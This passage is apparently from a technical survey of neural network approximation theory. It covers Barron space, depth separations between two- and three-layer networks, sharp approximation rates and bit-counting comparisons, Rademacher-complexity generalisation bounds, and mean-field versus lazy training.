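A ReLU neuron bends only along its hyperplane. If the slope of f jumps at a point x, the jump must come from neurons whose hyperplanes pass through x, and it cannot exceed those neurons' total size. Because the total size of all neurons is finite, only finitely many hyperplanes can carry more than any given positive amount of it, and only countably many can carry any at all. E and Wojtowytsch remove these hyperplanes and repeat the argument for families of hyperplanes that share a lower-dimensional flat piece. The remaining neurons are spread too thinly to produce kinks.

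The distance from the unit circle in the plane, which is the absolute value of |x| − 1, has an infinite Barron norm. Its slope changes from −1 to 1 across the circle, a jump of 2, so the neurons whose lines pass through any given point of the circle must have a total size of at least 2. A line meets the circle in at most two points, so N points on the circle require neurons of total size at least N, and N can be as large as we like. The distance from a sphere in d dimensions also has an infinite Barron norm, because it reduces to this case on a plane through the centre.

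The distance from a point belongs to Barron space. If we average σ(w·x) over all unit vectors w, the result depends only on |x| and is proportional to it, so

|x| = c_d × (average of σ(w·x)).

The constant c_d is about √(2πd), or 25 for d = 100. All the hyperplanes pass through the origin, and their bends average out everywhere else.

| Function | Where its kinks lie | In Barron space? |
|---|---|---|
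| σ(w·x + b) | One hyperplane | Yes |
| Distance from a point | One point | Yes |
| √(x₁² + x₂²) with d = 3 | One line | Yes |
| max(x₁, x₂) | The hyperplane x₁ = x₂ | Yes |
| max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | Three half-planes that meet in a line, for d = 3 | No |
| σ(x₁)σ(x₂) | Two half-lines that form a corner, for d = 2 | No |
| Distance from a sphere | The sphere and its centre | No |
| σ(x₂ − x₁²) | A parabola, for d = 2 | No |

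The product of two Barron functions on an interval is always a Barron function, but in higher dimensions it may not be, as σ(x₁)σ(x₂) shows. E and Wojtowytsch prove that the only smooth changes of variables with smooth inverses that keep every Barron function in the space are affine.

A function outside Barron space can still be easy to approximate. For example, rounding off the kink in the distance from a circle makes the function smooth near the circle and gives it a finite Barron norm. The norm grows as the rounding gets tighter, and the dimension determines how fast it has to grow.

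### How slowly the error can fall

Every two-layer ReLU network of finite width has a finite Barron norm, so by the universal approximation theorem Barron space is dense in the continuous functions on the cube. We can therefore approximate any continuous target as closely as we like if we allow a large enough norm. In *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) proved that for some targets of bounded slope, the necessary norm grows extremely fast as the allowed error shrinks.

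Let Q be the largest norm we allow. In high dimension d, there is a function with slope at most 1 for which the best possible error falls no faster than about Q^(−2/(d−2)). More precisely, for any exponent γ > 2/(d − 2) and any constant C, the error exceeds C·Q^(−γ) for arbitrarily large values of Q. At the rate Q^(−2/(d−2)), halving the error takes about 512 times the norm when d = 20 and about 10¹⁵ times the norm when d = 102.

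At this rate, an error of ε requires Q of order ε^(−(d−2)/2). The direct theorem then guarantees this error with a width of order Q²/ε² = ε^(−d), the same as for a grid. However, E and Wojtowytsch prove a lower bound on the norm, which does not exclude a narrower network with very large weights.

The proof compares how well we can estimate averages from samples. We can choose n points in the cube so that every function with Barron norm at most 1 has an average over those points within K/√n of its average over the cube. Here K is 2√(2 log(2d)), or about 5.4 for d = 20, so a million points give an error of at most about 0.0054.

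No comparable result holds for functions with slope at most 1. For example, let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample point, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. D is zero at every sample point, but with a million sample points in a 20-dimensional cube, its average over the cube is at least 0.2, because most of the cube is far from all of them.

Suppose a function f of norm Q stays within δ of D everywhere. Its average over the sample points is at most δ and its average over the cube is at least 0.2 − δ, but the two can differ by at most 0.0054Q. Therefore

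δ ≥ (0.2 − 0.0054Q)/2,

which is about 0.07 for Q = 10. Choosing the best number of points for each Q gives the exponent 2/(d − 2). The function D changes with Q, so E and Wojtowytsch add up many such functions with rapidly shrinking weights to get one target that is hard for infinitely many values of Q. To extend the result to the mean-square error, they replace the values at the sample points by averages over small balls.

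The argument uses only the fact that a few samples are enough to estimate the averages of all Barron functions at once. Any class of functions with this property approximates some functions of bounded slope slowly. Multi-layer networks with a small path norm have this property, as do very deep residual networks of bounded width, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Depth alone therefore does not remove the slow rate. E and Wojtowytsch conjecture that approximation is also slow for some targets with any fixed number of derivatives. For mean-field training, *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) derives a related limit: the error on new data may fall no faster than t^(−4/(d−2)) with training time t.

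### What a second hidden layer adds

Depth helps with particular functions. A three-layer network passes the features of its first hidden layer through a second hidden layer before the readout. It can represent max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) exactly by taking the larger number of each pair and then the larger of the two results. In the same way, ⌈log₂ d⌉ hidden layers are enough for the maximum of d numbers. A second hidden layer also allows kinks along curves, such as the kink of σ(x₂ − h(x₁)) along the graph of a Barron function h.

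For radial functions, the first hidden layer can approximate the square of each coordinate, and the second can apply a one-variable function to their sum. Eldan and Shamir proved that some radial functions need this second hidden layer unless the network is exponentially wide. For every large enough input dimension d, they construct an input distribution and a function g with values between −2 and 2 that a three-layer network of width of order d^(19/4) can compute. There is a positive constant c, independent of d, such that every two-layer network of width at most ce^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c. The theorem holds for practically all activations and puts no limit on the weights.

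Their g closely approximates a function that equals 1 or −1 on each of about d² thin spherical shells, with radii of order √d. To prove the lower bound, they choose the input density φ², where the Fourier transform of φ is 1 on a ball of volume 1 and 0 outside it. The mean squared error of a network f is then the integral of (fφ − gφ)², which they compute from the Fourier transforms of fφ and gφ.

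A single neuron varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a line through the origin. Multiplying the neuron by φ thickens this line into a tube with the radius of the ball, so the transform of a two-layer network of width m, multiplied by φ, lies inside m tubes. In 100 dimensions, one tube covers only about 10⁻³¹ of the sphere centered at the origin with twice the ball's radius. The transform of gφ is spread almost evenly over all directions, and because g oscillates rapidly, much of it lies far from the origin. The tubes cover almost none of that part unless m is exponentially large.

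The indicator of a ball, which is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside, is a simpler target that also separates the two depths. Each shell in the construction is the difference of two balls. If narrow two-layer networks could approximate every such indicator well enough, adding about 2d² of them would approximate the whole function, which is impossible. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) concludes that, for some ball, a two-layer network needs exponential width to get the mean squared error below the order of 1/d⁴. Three-layer networks can approximate these indicators with polynomial width.

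### Dimension, slope and accuracy

These separations use targets that vary rapidly or permitted errors that shrink as d grows. The two conditions are interchangeable, because dividing a function of slope L by L gives it slope 1 and divides the permitted error by L. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) asked in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* whether approximation is still hard when both the slope and the accuracy stay fixed.

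For radial functions it does not. Safran and colleagues proved that for every radial function with slope at most 1 on the unit ball, some two-layer network has worst-case error at most ε and width at most

exp(O(ε⁻⁹ log(d/ε))).

For fixed ε, the width bound is a power of d. The proof first approximates |x|², |x|⁴ and the other even powers of |x| by two-layer networks of polynomial width, then combines these powers into a polynomial close to the target. The result covers the distance from a sphere of radius 1/2, although that function lies outside Barron space. But the exponent of d is of order ε⁻⁹, or a billion for ε = 0.1 before constants, so the theorem rules out exponential growth in d but the width is too large to use in practice.

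They also proved a bound of (1/ε)^(O(d)), which is polynomial in 1/ε for each fixed d. No bound can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. One counterexample is sin(2πd³|x|²)/(2πd³), though the proof assumes that the weights are at most exponentially large in d. For d = 10, this function's absolute value never exceeds 0.00016, so the zero function already approximates it well, and the function is hard to approximate only at much finer accuracy.

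Another counterexample is max(0, 1 − |x|), a cone that falls from 1 at the origin to 0 on the unit sphere. Two-layer networks need width exponential in d to approximate it with a root-mean-square error of order 1/d⁶ under a suitable distribution. With a second hidden layer, polynomial width is enough, because |x| has a Barron norm of order √d and one more ReLU turns |x| into the cone.

Safran and colleagues left open whether some non-radial function of bounded slope requires depth at fixed accuracy. A later paper with the same main title, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024), gives such a function. Two-layer networks need width exponential in the dimension to approximate it to within a constant error on the unit ball, so the exponential gap can come from the dimension alone.

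Recent work removes other restrictions. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) treats Gaussian inputs and includes a Lean-verified proof of the upper bound for three layers. For a root-mean-square error of ε, the network needs width at most a constant times d^(5/2)(d + log(1/ε))/ε, with weights of order d + log(1/ε). *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves exponential separations between all adjacent fixed depths of ReLU networks. Earlier exponential lower bounds had ruled out only networks with a single hidden layer.

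### Can training find the deeper network?

A depth separation establishes which networks exist, but *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (Ren, Zhou and Ge, 2023) also proves that training finds a good three-layer network for the cone max(0, 1 − |x|). The network first computes a single number F(x), the average of |w|σ(w·x) over m₁ neurons, and then averages m₂ ReLU neurons that take F(x) as input. Training changes both groups of neurons. The loss falls to ε with high probability when m₂ is constant and both m₁ and the training time are polynomial in d and 1/ε. The inputs follow the distribution for which Safran and colleagues proved that two-layer networks fail.

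The network suits the target closely because its first-layer weights start out evenly spread over a small sphere, which makes F(x) close to a multiple of |x| before training when m₁ is large. In the limit of infinite width, symmetry preserves this form, so training has to find little more than the right scale and threshold. Much of the proof shows that the small asymmetries of a finite network do not grow exponentially during training.

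The input distribution also has such heavy tails that |x|² has no finite average, so Ren and colleagues cap the size of the gradients. They expect the training result to hold without the cap for better-behaved symmetric distributions. The separation holds only at an accuracy of order 1/d⁶, because the lower bound for two-layer networks requires that accuracy.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a separation at constant accuracy for functions of d bits that combine their inputs in log₂ d quadratic stages. The functions have root-mean-square size 1, and every constant-depth network that meets the paper's conditions has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4. A training algorithm for logarithmic-depth networks learns the same functions efficiently.

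### Barron norms for deep networks

Describing which functions deep networks approximate efficiently requires a counterpart of the Barron norm for several layers. E and Wojtowytsch use a sequence of spaces, one for each number of hidden layers, starting with Barron space. If f belongs to the space for k hidden layers and the components of g belong to the space for l, then f(g(x)) belongs to the space for k + l. The product of two functions from one space belongs to the next space, because multiplication of two numbers is a Barron function on a bounded region.

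Welper's paper of November 2026 starts instead from the variance calculation in Barron's proof. For a two-layer network, the smallest variance of one randomly drawn neuron, over all distributions that represent f exactly, is a slightly sharper version of the squared Barron norm. For a deep network with layer widths m₁, …, m_L, Welper proves that the smallest expected loss is

B₁²/(2m₁) + … + B_L²/(2m_L),

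minimised over what the inner layers compute, up to terms of order 1/m², where m is the smallest width. The number B_l² is the smallest possible variance of a random unit in layer l, with each deviation weighted by its effect on the final loss. To derive the formula, Welper expands the loss around the infinitely wide network. The first-order terms average to zero and the second-order terms give the variances. For a fixed total width, the sum is smallest when each layer's width is proportional to its B_l.

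The error of a deep network still falls like 1/m, as for two layers, so depth can help only by making the constants finite or small for more functions. Whether it does depends on what the inner layers compute. The infinitely wide limit of a two-layer network must equal the target, but in a deep network only the last layer has to match it, which leaves the earlier layers free. For a radial target, an inner layer could compute |x|, |x|² or something useless, and each choice gives different values of B_l.

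Welper leaves finding the best inner layers to future work. His theorem also assumes bounded weights and layers with seven bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU in the deeper layers. We can use the formula to compare two given designs for a deep network, but not yet to identify which functions have an efficient design.

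## The cost in neurons, bits and samples

Random sampling gives two-layer networks of width m a root-mean-square error of order 1/√m for functions of Barron norm 1. This method doesn't use the similarity between functions computed by neurons with similar weights. Using it gives a faster rate, and the best possible exponent for ReLU is now known.

### The sharp exponent

Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, found the exponent for all powers of ReLU. Let the activation be max(z, 0)ᵏ, so that k = 1 is ReLU and k = 0 is the step function, and consider all functions with variation norm at most 1 for that activation. The best network of width m has a root-mean-square error of at most the order of

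m^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)),

and no larger exponent holds for the whole class. For ReLU the exponent is 1/2 + 3/(2d). Makovoz had already improved on 1/√m for some sigmoids, but lower bounds had matched the upper ones only for steps in two dimensions.

| Activation | Exponent for d = 2 | Neurons needed to halve the error | Exponent for d = 100 | Neurons needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
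| Any, by random sampling | 0.5 | 4 times as many | 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Step | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.505 | 3.95 times |
| ReLU | 1.25 | 1.7 times | 0.515 | 3.84 times |
| ReLU squared | 1.75 | 1.5 times | 0.525 | 3.74 times |

With 10,000 ReLU neurons, the extra factor m^(−3/(2d)) is 1/1,000 for d = 2 and 0.87 for d = 100. Raising ReLU to a higher power k improves the exponent but gives a smaller class of smoother functions. The improvement, (k + 1/2)/d, has the same form as the classical exponent s/d for functions with s derivatives, and both approach zero as d grows.

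The gain comes from approximating each neuron with nearby reference neurons before sampling. A ReLU neuron has a direction and a bias, which together vary over a d-dimensional set. In their proof, Siegel and Xu divide this set into m cells of diameter about m^(−1/d) and choose d + 1 reference neurons in each cell. A weighted sum of these approximates any other neuron in the cell with an error of order m^(−3/(2d)). Random sampling is then needed only for the remainders, and it multiplies their size by 1/√m. In 100 dimensions, however, each of a million cells still has a diameter about 0.87 times that of the whole set, so the remainders are hardly smaller than the neurons.

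Siegel and Xu warn that the constants may be large. Their construction uses about (d + 2)m neurons, or 102m for d = 100. With that many neurons, plain random sampling would have about a tenth of the error it has with m neurons. If we ignore all other constants, the refined construction becomes more accurate than plain sampling only when m exceeds about 10⁶⁷.

The lower bound depends on how much information the functions in the class can carry. For ReLU, Siegel and Xu use ripples that each vary in one direction and vanish outside a slab of thickness about 1/q. About q^(d−1) directions and q positions along each give M = qᵈ ripples. A ripple with variation norm of order 1 has height about 1/q, so its root-mean-square size is about q^(−3/2), which equals M^(−3/(2d)). Their shape makes the ripples nearly orthogonal.

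Averaging all M ripples, each with a plus or minus sign, gives a function in the class for every choice of signs. Two averages whose signs differ in a fixed fraction of places are about M^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) apart, so specifying an average to that accuracy takes on the order of M bits. A network of width m with bounded weights has about dm weights, and storing each accurately enough takes on the order of log m bits. Such networks therefore cannot approximate all the averages to that accuracy once M is much larger than m log m. The resulting lower bound on the error has the same exponent as the upper bound, with m log m in place of m.

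The same ripples give a lower bound for features fixed in advance. On this class, the best m fixed features have a worst-case root-mean-square error of order m^(−3/(2d)), so choosing the features to suit the target reduces the error by a factor of about √m for every d. For d = 100, halving the error takes 3.8 times as many adjustable neurons, or about 10²⁰ times as many fixed features.

### Worst-case error

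The mean-square argument only needs the errors of independently drawn neurons to cancel on average over the inputs, but a small worst-case error requires them to cancel at every input at once. For some sets of bounded features, the worst-case error can fall arbitrarily slowly as neurons are added. However, *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) proves that for the kth power of ReLU on the unit ball in d dimensions, the worst-case error has the same exponent as the mean-square error, 1/2 + (2k+1)/(2d). This rate can be reached with output weights whose absolute values add up to no more than the target's norm.

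The proof uses the fact that each neuron bends along a single hyperplane. For any N neurons and any δ between 0 and 1, we can choose at most (C/δ)ᵈ points in the ball so that every x in the ball is close to one of them and separated from it by fewer than δN of the neurons' hyperplanes. Controlling the error at these finitely many points therefore controls it throughout the ball.

Derivatives converge more slowly because each order of differentiation lowers the exponent by 1/d. For ReLU with d = 2, the exponent is 1.25 for the function's values and 0.75 for its gradient. The constants again depend on d, and Siegel does not compute them.

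### Weights with unlimited precision

A rate per neuron can mislead if the digits of a few weights encode the whole target, as in the single-neuron example of Leshno and colleagues. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an example with only three parameters. The formula

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down to an integer, can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] arbitrarily closely.

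For example, if θ₃ = 100, the formula divides the interval into 100 cells and has the constant value θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos j) on cell j. The numbers cos 0, cos 1, cos 2, … satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients, so as θ₂ grows, the 100 angles θ₂ cos j come as close as we like to any 100 angles we choose.

Suppose each angle has to be within 1% of a full turn of its target. A typical θ₂ has a 1/50 chance of meeting this condition in each cell, and so a 50^(−100) chance in all 100 cells. The first suitable θ₂ is usually around 10¹⁷⁰, which takes about 560 bits to write down. A table that records one of 50 levels for each cell takes the same number of bits, so using the formula saves no storage.

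Two-layer ReLU networks gain little from unlimited precision. Siegel gives a lower bound on the approximation error, of order (m log m)^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)), that holds without any limit on the weights. The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points at which the networks' outputs can take every combination of signs. For width m, it is at most of order m log m. Networks that can closely approximate every pattern of upward and downward bumps on a grid need a VC dimension at least as large as the number of bumps. Width is therefore a fair measure of size for these networks, up to constants and logarithms. Whether the logarithms are necessary is an open problem.

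### Counting bits

Mao and Xu compare methods by the number of bits they need to store an approximation. An encoding with N bits assigns each function in a class to one of 2ᴺ fixed functions, and its accuracy is the largest error over the class. The best possible accuracy is the metric entropy of the class, defined as the smallest radius for which 2ᴺ balls cover it. The two are equal because we can use the centres of the balls as the fixed functions. (Other authors use "metric entropy" for the number of bits at a given radius.)

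A set of low dimension can have a larger metric entropy than one of high dimension. With 10 bits we can locate a point on an interval of length 4,096 only to within 2. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, a single ball of radius 1/2 covers the unit cube in any number of dimensions, so we need no bits to locate a point in the cube to within 1/2.

To convert a rate per parameter into a rate per bit, we need to know how accurately a method must store each parameter. For a two-layer ReLU network with P parameters and large d, about 1.5 log₂ P bits per parameter plus a constant are enough. For a million parameters, that is roughly 30 bits each plus the constant. The table gives Mao and Xu's bounds on the root-mean-square error, omitting constants.

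| Target class | Method | Error with P parameters | Error with N bits | Best possible with N bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r square-integrable derivatives | Polynomials | P^(−r/d) | (N/log N)^(−r/d) | N^(−r/d) |
| r square-integrable derivatives | Deep ReLU networks of fixed width | P^(−2r/d) | N^(−2r/(3d)) | N^(−r/d) |
| (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives | Two-layer ReLU networks with fixed features | P^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | (N/log N)^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | N^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) |
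| Barron space for ReLU | Two-layer ReLU networks | P^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | (N/log N)^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | N^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) |

The error of deep networks of fixed width falls with the number of parameters P at twice the exponent for polynomials. But the construction uses weights that may grow exponentially with depth, and rounding errors can multiply from layer to layer. To control these errors, Mao and Xu allow on the order of P² bits for each parameter, or P³ in total, so the guaranteed rate per bit is worse than for polynomials. They note that a better construction might improve this rate, but no construction using N bits can do better than N^(−r/d), up to a constant factor.

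They answer no to the question in their title, and attribute the dimension-free rate to the small complexity of the target class rather than to any intrinsic advantage of neural networks. Sparse grids, a classical method, also have a rate that hardly depends on d. With P parameters, their error is of order P^(−2)(log P)^(3(d−1)) for functions whose mixed derivatives are square-integrable up to order 2 in every variable at once. This class has nearly the same metric entropy as the functions with 2d ordinary derivatives. The logarithmic factor can still be large, since (log P)²⁷ is about 10³¹ for d = 10 and a million parameters.

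For d = 100, Barron space has the same metric entropy, up to constants, as the class of functions with about 51 derivatives, so storing a function to a given accuracy takes a similar number of bits in either class. The classes contain different functions, however. A single ReLU neuron belongs to Barron space but does not have even two square-integrable derivatives. Fixed features reach the best rate on the smooth class, but on Barron space their error falls only like P^(−3/(2d)). Adjustable features are therefore still useful, though the equal entropies show that their advantage is confined to classes small enough for each function to have a short description.

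### Barron's trade-off between width and data

A learner has to estimate the weights from examples, and a wider network has more of them to estimate. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined this cost with his approximation theorem. The learner receives n independent pairs (x, y), where y is bounded and may be noisy, and the target f(x) is the average of y at x. From a finite grid of possible weights, it picks the sigmoidal network of width m with the smallest squared error on the examples, and clips the output to the known range of y. The expected squared distance from f on new inputs is then at most of order

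C_f²/m + (md/n) log n.

Here the inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, and C_f measures each frequency by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates.

The first term is the approximation error. The second depends on the number of networks in the grid, K. A network whose true error exceeds the best one's by Δ can still have a lower error on the examples by luck, with a probability that falls roughly like e^(−cnΔ) for some constant c. The chance that this happens for at least one of the K networks is at most about Ke^(−cnΔ), which is small once Δ is a few times (log K)/(cn). A network of width m has m(d + 2) + 1 weights. If the grid spacing is polynomially small in n, each weight has polynomially many possible values, so log K is of order md log n.

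Widening the network lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = C_f √(n/(d log n)),

and the bound is then 2C_f √(d log n/n). For C_f = 5, d = 100 and 100 million examples, taking the unknown constants as 1, the best width is about 1,170 and the bound on the mean squared error is about 0.043. The network has about 120,000 weights, far fewer than there are examples.

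Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving this bound takes four times as much data in any dimension. For functions with s bounded derivatives, the best possible squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)), so with s = 2 and d = 100, halving the error takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much data. The rate reaches n^(−1/2) only when s = d/2, which is close to the smoothness at which the metric entropies agree. As with approximation, the constant C_f may grow exponentially with d.

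The best width depends on C_f, which a learner usually doesn't know. Barron showed that one can choose the width from the data by adding to the training error a penalty proportional to the number of bits needed to describe the network, divided by n. This gives a bound of the same order as if C_f were known.

### Limiting the weights instead of the width

Barron's second term is too large to give a useful bound once the network has more weights than there are examples, which is common in practice. Limiting the size of the weights gives a bound that does not grow with the network's width.

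The argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. We replace the labels of the n training inputs by random signs ξ₁, …, ξₙ, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function f in the class that makes

[ξ₁f(x₁) + … + ξₙf(xₙ)]/n

as large as possible. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over the random signs. If it is large, a function can do well on the training data by luck. If it is small, every function in the class has nearly the same average loss on the training data as on new data, provided the loss is bounded and does not change too steeply.

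For ReLU networks with path norm at most Q and inputs in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018) bounds the Rademacher complexity by

2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n).

The width does not appear because, after rescaling, the network is a weighted sum of neurons of size 1 whose weights have total size at most Q. Its fit to the noise is therefore at most Q times that of the best single neuron, however many neurons it has.

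We still need to bound how well one neuron can fit noise. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so by a standard lemma, applying it does not raise the Rademacher complexity. We can therefore replace the neuron by a linear function u·x, where the absolute values of the coordinates of u add up to 1 and the bias counts as one more input that always equals 1. The best u puts all its weight on the coordinate where the sum ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ is largest in absolute value. Each coordinate of this sum is a random walk with n steps of length at most 1, so it is typically no larger than √n. The largest of d such walks is on average at most √(2n ln(2d)). Dividing by n gives the bound, and the extra factor of 2 allows for output weights of either sign.

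For Q = 10, d = 100 and a million examples, the bound is 0.065, whether the network has a hundred neurons or ten million. Raising d to 10,000 increases it by only 37%. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) extends the approach to other activations. With high probability, the training loss and the expected loss on new data differ by at most order (path norm + 1)√(log d/n). This bound holds for all weights at once, so one can evaluate it after training.

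By the direct theorem, some network of width m approximates a target f in Barron space with path norm at most 2‖f‖ and squared error at most 3‖f‖²/m. Together with the complexity bound, this gives the best-fitting network with that path norm an expected error on new data of order

‖f‖²/m + ‖f‖ √(log d/n),

if the outputs are bounded. Increasing m now reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so no width is too large. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) uses the Barron norm as a penalty in the same way for classification.

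Bach bounded the prediction error of networks of unlimited width whose variation norm is suitably limited. The method can adapt to several kinds of structure in the target, and the user doesn't need to specify which is present. The table gives his bounds on the excess loss, and the last column omits logarithmic factors.

| Target | Bound on the excess loss | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
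| Affine function | √d · n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Network of k ReLU neurons | k√d · n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Sum of k functions of one direction each | k√d · n^(−1/4) log n | 16 times |
| Function of 3 unknown directions | √d · n^(−1/6) log n | 64 times |
| No such structure, d = 100 | n^(−1/103) log n | 10³¹ times |

These guarantees apply to the network that fits the data best within the allowed class, however much computation it takes to find. In the example with 100 million samples, Barron's grid contains more than 10^900,000 networks, and his theorem assumes that the learner picks the best of them. Bounds based on the path norm apply to any network that training returns, but they limit only the gap between its training loss and its loss on new data. Both losses can still be large, and minimising the training loss can be NP-hard.

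## What a mean-field model can represent

Bounds based on the path norm do not get worse as a network gets wider, so we can let the width go to infinity without weakening them. A mean-field model takes this limit and describes the network by the distribution π of its neurons instead of a list of weights. The network's output is the average of aσ(w·x + b) under π. The definition of the Barron norm uses the same average, but here π changes as the network trains. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where a mean-field theory replaces the forces between many particles with their average effect. In *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) trace the idea to results like Barron's theorem, whose proof treats a network as a sample from a distribution of neurons. If only the distribution matters, many different sets of weights should work equally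 well, and adding neurons to an already wide network should change little.

E and Wojtowytsch compare two ways of describing training to two ways of describing a flowing liquid. We can follow each neuron from its starting position, or track how the density of neurons changes at each fixed position. Both descriptions give the same function at every moment.

### Finite second moments and Barron space

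The second moment of π is the average of a² + |w|² + b². For ReLU, the distributions with a finite second moment represent exactly the functions in Barron space. The inequality that links weight decay to the norm bounds a neuron's size by ½[a² + (|w| + |b|)²], which has a finite average when the second moment is finite. Conversely, we can represent any Barron function f by neurons that all have size ‖f‖, and balance each one so that |a| and |w| + |b| both equal √‖f‖. These neurons are bounded, so their second moment is finite.

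The Barron norm is therefore the smallest average of ½[a² + (|w| + |b|)²] that any distribution representing f can have. So in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Wojtowytsch and E define the norm using only distributions with a finite second moment, which doesn't change its value.

If a model's second moment starts at a finite value N₀, it stays finite throughout training by gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. The loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed. Since the loss starts at R₀ and cannot fall below zero, the integral of the mean squared speed over training is at most R₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared distance that the neurons have moved by time t is then at most R₀t. The second moment is therefore at most 2(N₀ + R₀t), which is the bound that E and Wojtowytsch state, so the model can leave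 Barron space only in the limit of infinite training time.

### What infinite width adds

By Barron's sampling argument, some network of width m approximates a mean-field model f on the unit cube with a root-mean-square error of at most ‖f‖/√m. With ‖f‖ = 10 and 10,000 neurons, the bound is 0.1. If this mean-field model is within 0.1 of a target, some network of 10,000 neurons is within 0.2 of that target. Infinite width therefore adds few functions that finite networks cannot approximate closely.

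Unlike a finite ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, a mean-field model can represent curved smooth functions. On [0, 1], for example, x² is the average of 2σ(x − t) when t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An infinite sum of separate neurons, a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …, isn't enough. E and Wojtowytsch point out that if the sizes of the neurons have a finite sum, the resulting function is either affine or has a kink somewhere. Representing a curved smooth function therefore requires a continuous distribution of neurons.

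However, sampling neurons directly from a given π can fail even if π has a finite second moment. Suppose every neuron has b = 0 and a = w = T, where T is a random number that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. The average of T² is 3, so the model computes 3σ(x), which a single neuron can represent. But the average of T⁴ is infinite, and so is the expected squared error of a network sampled from π. The sampling argument works because we can first replace π with a distribution that represents the same function and makes this error finite.

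The neurons in a real network start as independent draws but then affect each other's training through the network's output. Mei and colleagues proved that, for any fixed length of training, a wide enough finite network still stays close to the mean-field model. The required width depends on how regular the data and the activation are, but not on the number of inputs, whereas an earlier theorem required many more neurons than inputs. Mei and colleagues' theorem allows the output weights to grow without limit during training, but it assumes bounded features, which excludes ReLU.

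### The factor in front of the sum

Mean-field models put the factor 1/m in front of the sum over neurons, but common ways of initialising a network correspond to 1/√m. For any finite m, both forms describe the same networks, because multiplying the output weights by √m converts one into the other. The choice of factor affects how far the neurons move in training.

Suppose the weights of a network with m neurons start at random values of size about 1. If every neuron moves by a small amount δ in a direction that improves the fit, the output changes by about mδ times the factor in front of the sum over neurons. To change the output by 1, each neuron must move by about 1 if the factor is 1/m, but only by about 1/√m if the factor is 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, 1/√m is 0.01, which is too small a move to change any one feature noticeably.

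| | Factor 1/m | Factor 1/√m |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output at the start, for m = 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Movement per neuron that changes the output by 1 | About 1 | About 0.01 |
| Limit of infinite width | An average over a changing distribution of neurons | A kernel method |
| Features in the limit | Change during training | Stay as they were at the start |

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. This happens when the loss falls substantially before the network's derivative with respect to its weights has changed much. For a two-layer network with smooth features and a factor α(m), the ratio of these two changes is on average at most of order

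1/√m + 1/(mα(m)),

provided that the neurons' initial outputs average to zero. With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network gets wider, so training becomes lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1. The mean-field factor is therefore the critical one, and every factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/m leads to the lazy regime.

A lazy network combines features fixed at initialisation, namely the initial neurons and their derivatives with respect to the weights. The lower bounds for fixed features therefore apply to it, even though all its weights are trainable.

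Laziness can come from the scale of a model's output as well as from its width. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and we multiply it by a large number α, the weights move by only about 1/α in a fixed training time. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the initial weights by 3 has the same effect as multiplying the output by 9.

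They tested this with a target made of three ReLU neurons. With small initial weights, the trained neurons lined up with the three in the target. The training loss also came close to zero when the initial weights were large, but the neurons hardly moved and did not line up with the target's. In 100 dimensions, the error on new data grew with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. Deep convolutional networks for image recognition also became less accurate in the lazy regime, which makes laziness an unlikely explanation for their success.

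Mei and colleagues showed that, for a suitable scale of the initial weights, a mean-field model first behaves like a kernel method and changes its features only later in training.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) extends the comparison to deep networks whose initial weights, multipliers and learning rates scale as powers of the width. It proves that every stable and nontrivial choice of these powers leads to either a kernel method or learned features, but not both. The standard choice leads to a kernel method. The paper instead proposes the maximal update parametrization, which is equivalent to the mean-field scaling for two-layer networks. The infinite-width limit of this parametrization did better than both the kernel limits and finite networks at word embedding and at recognising characters from a few examples.

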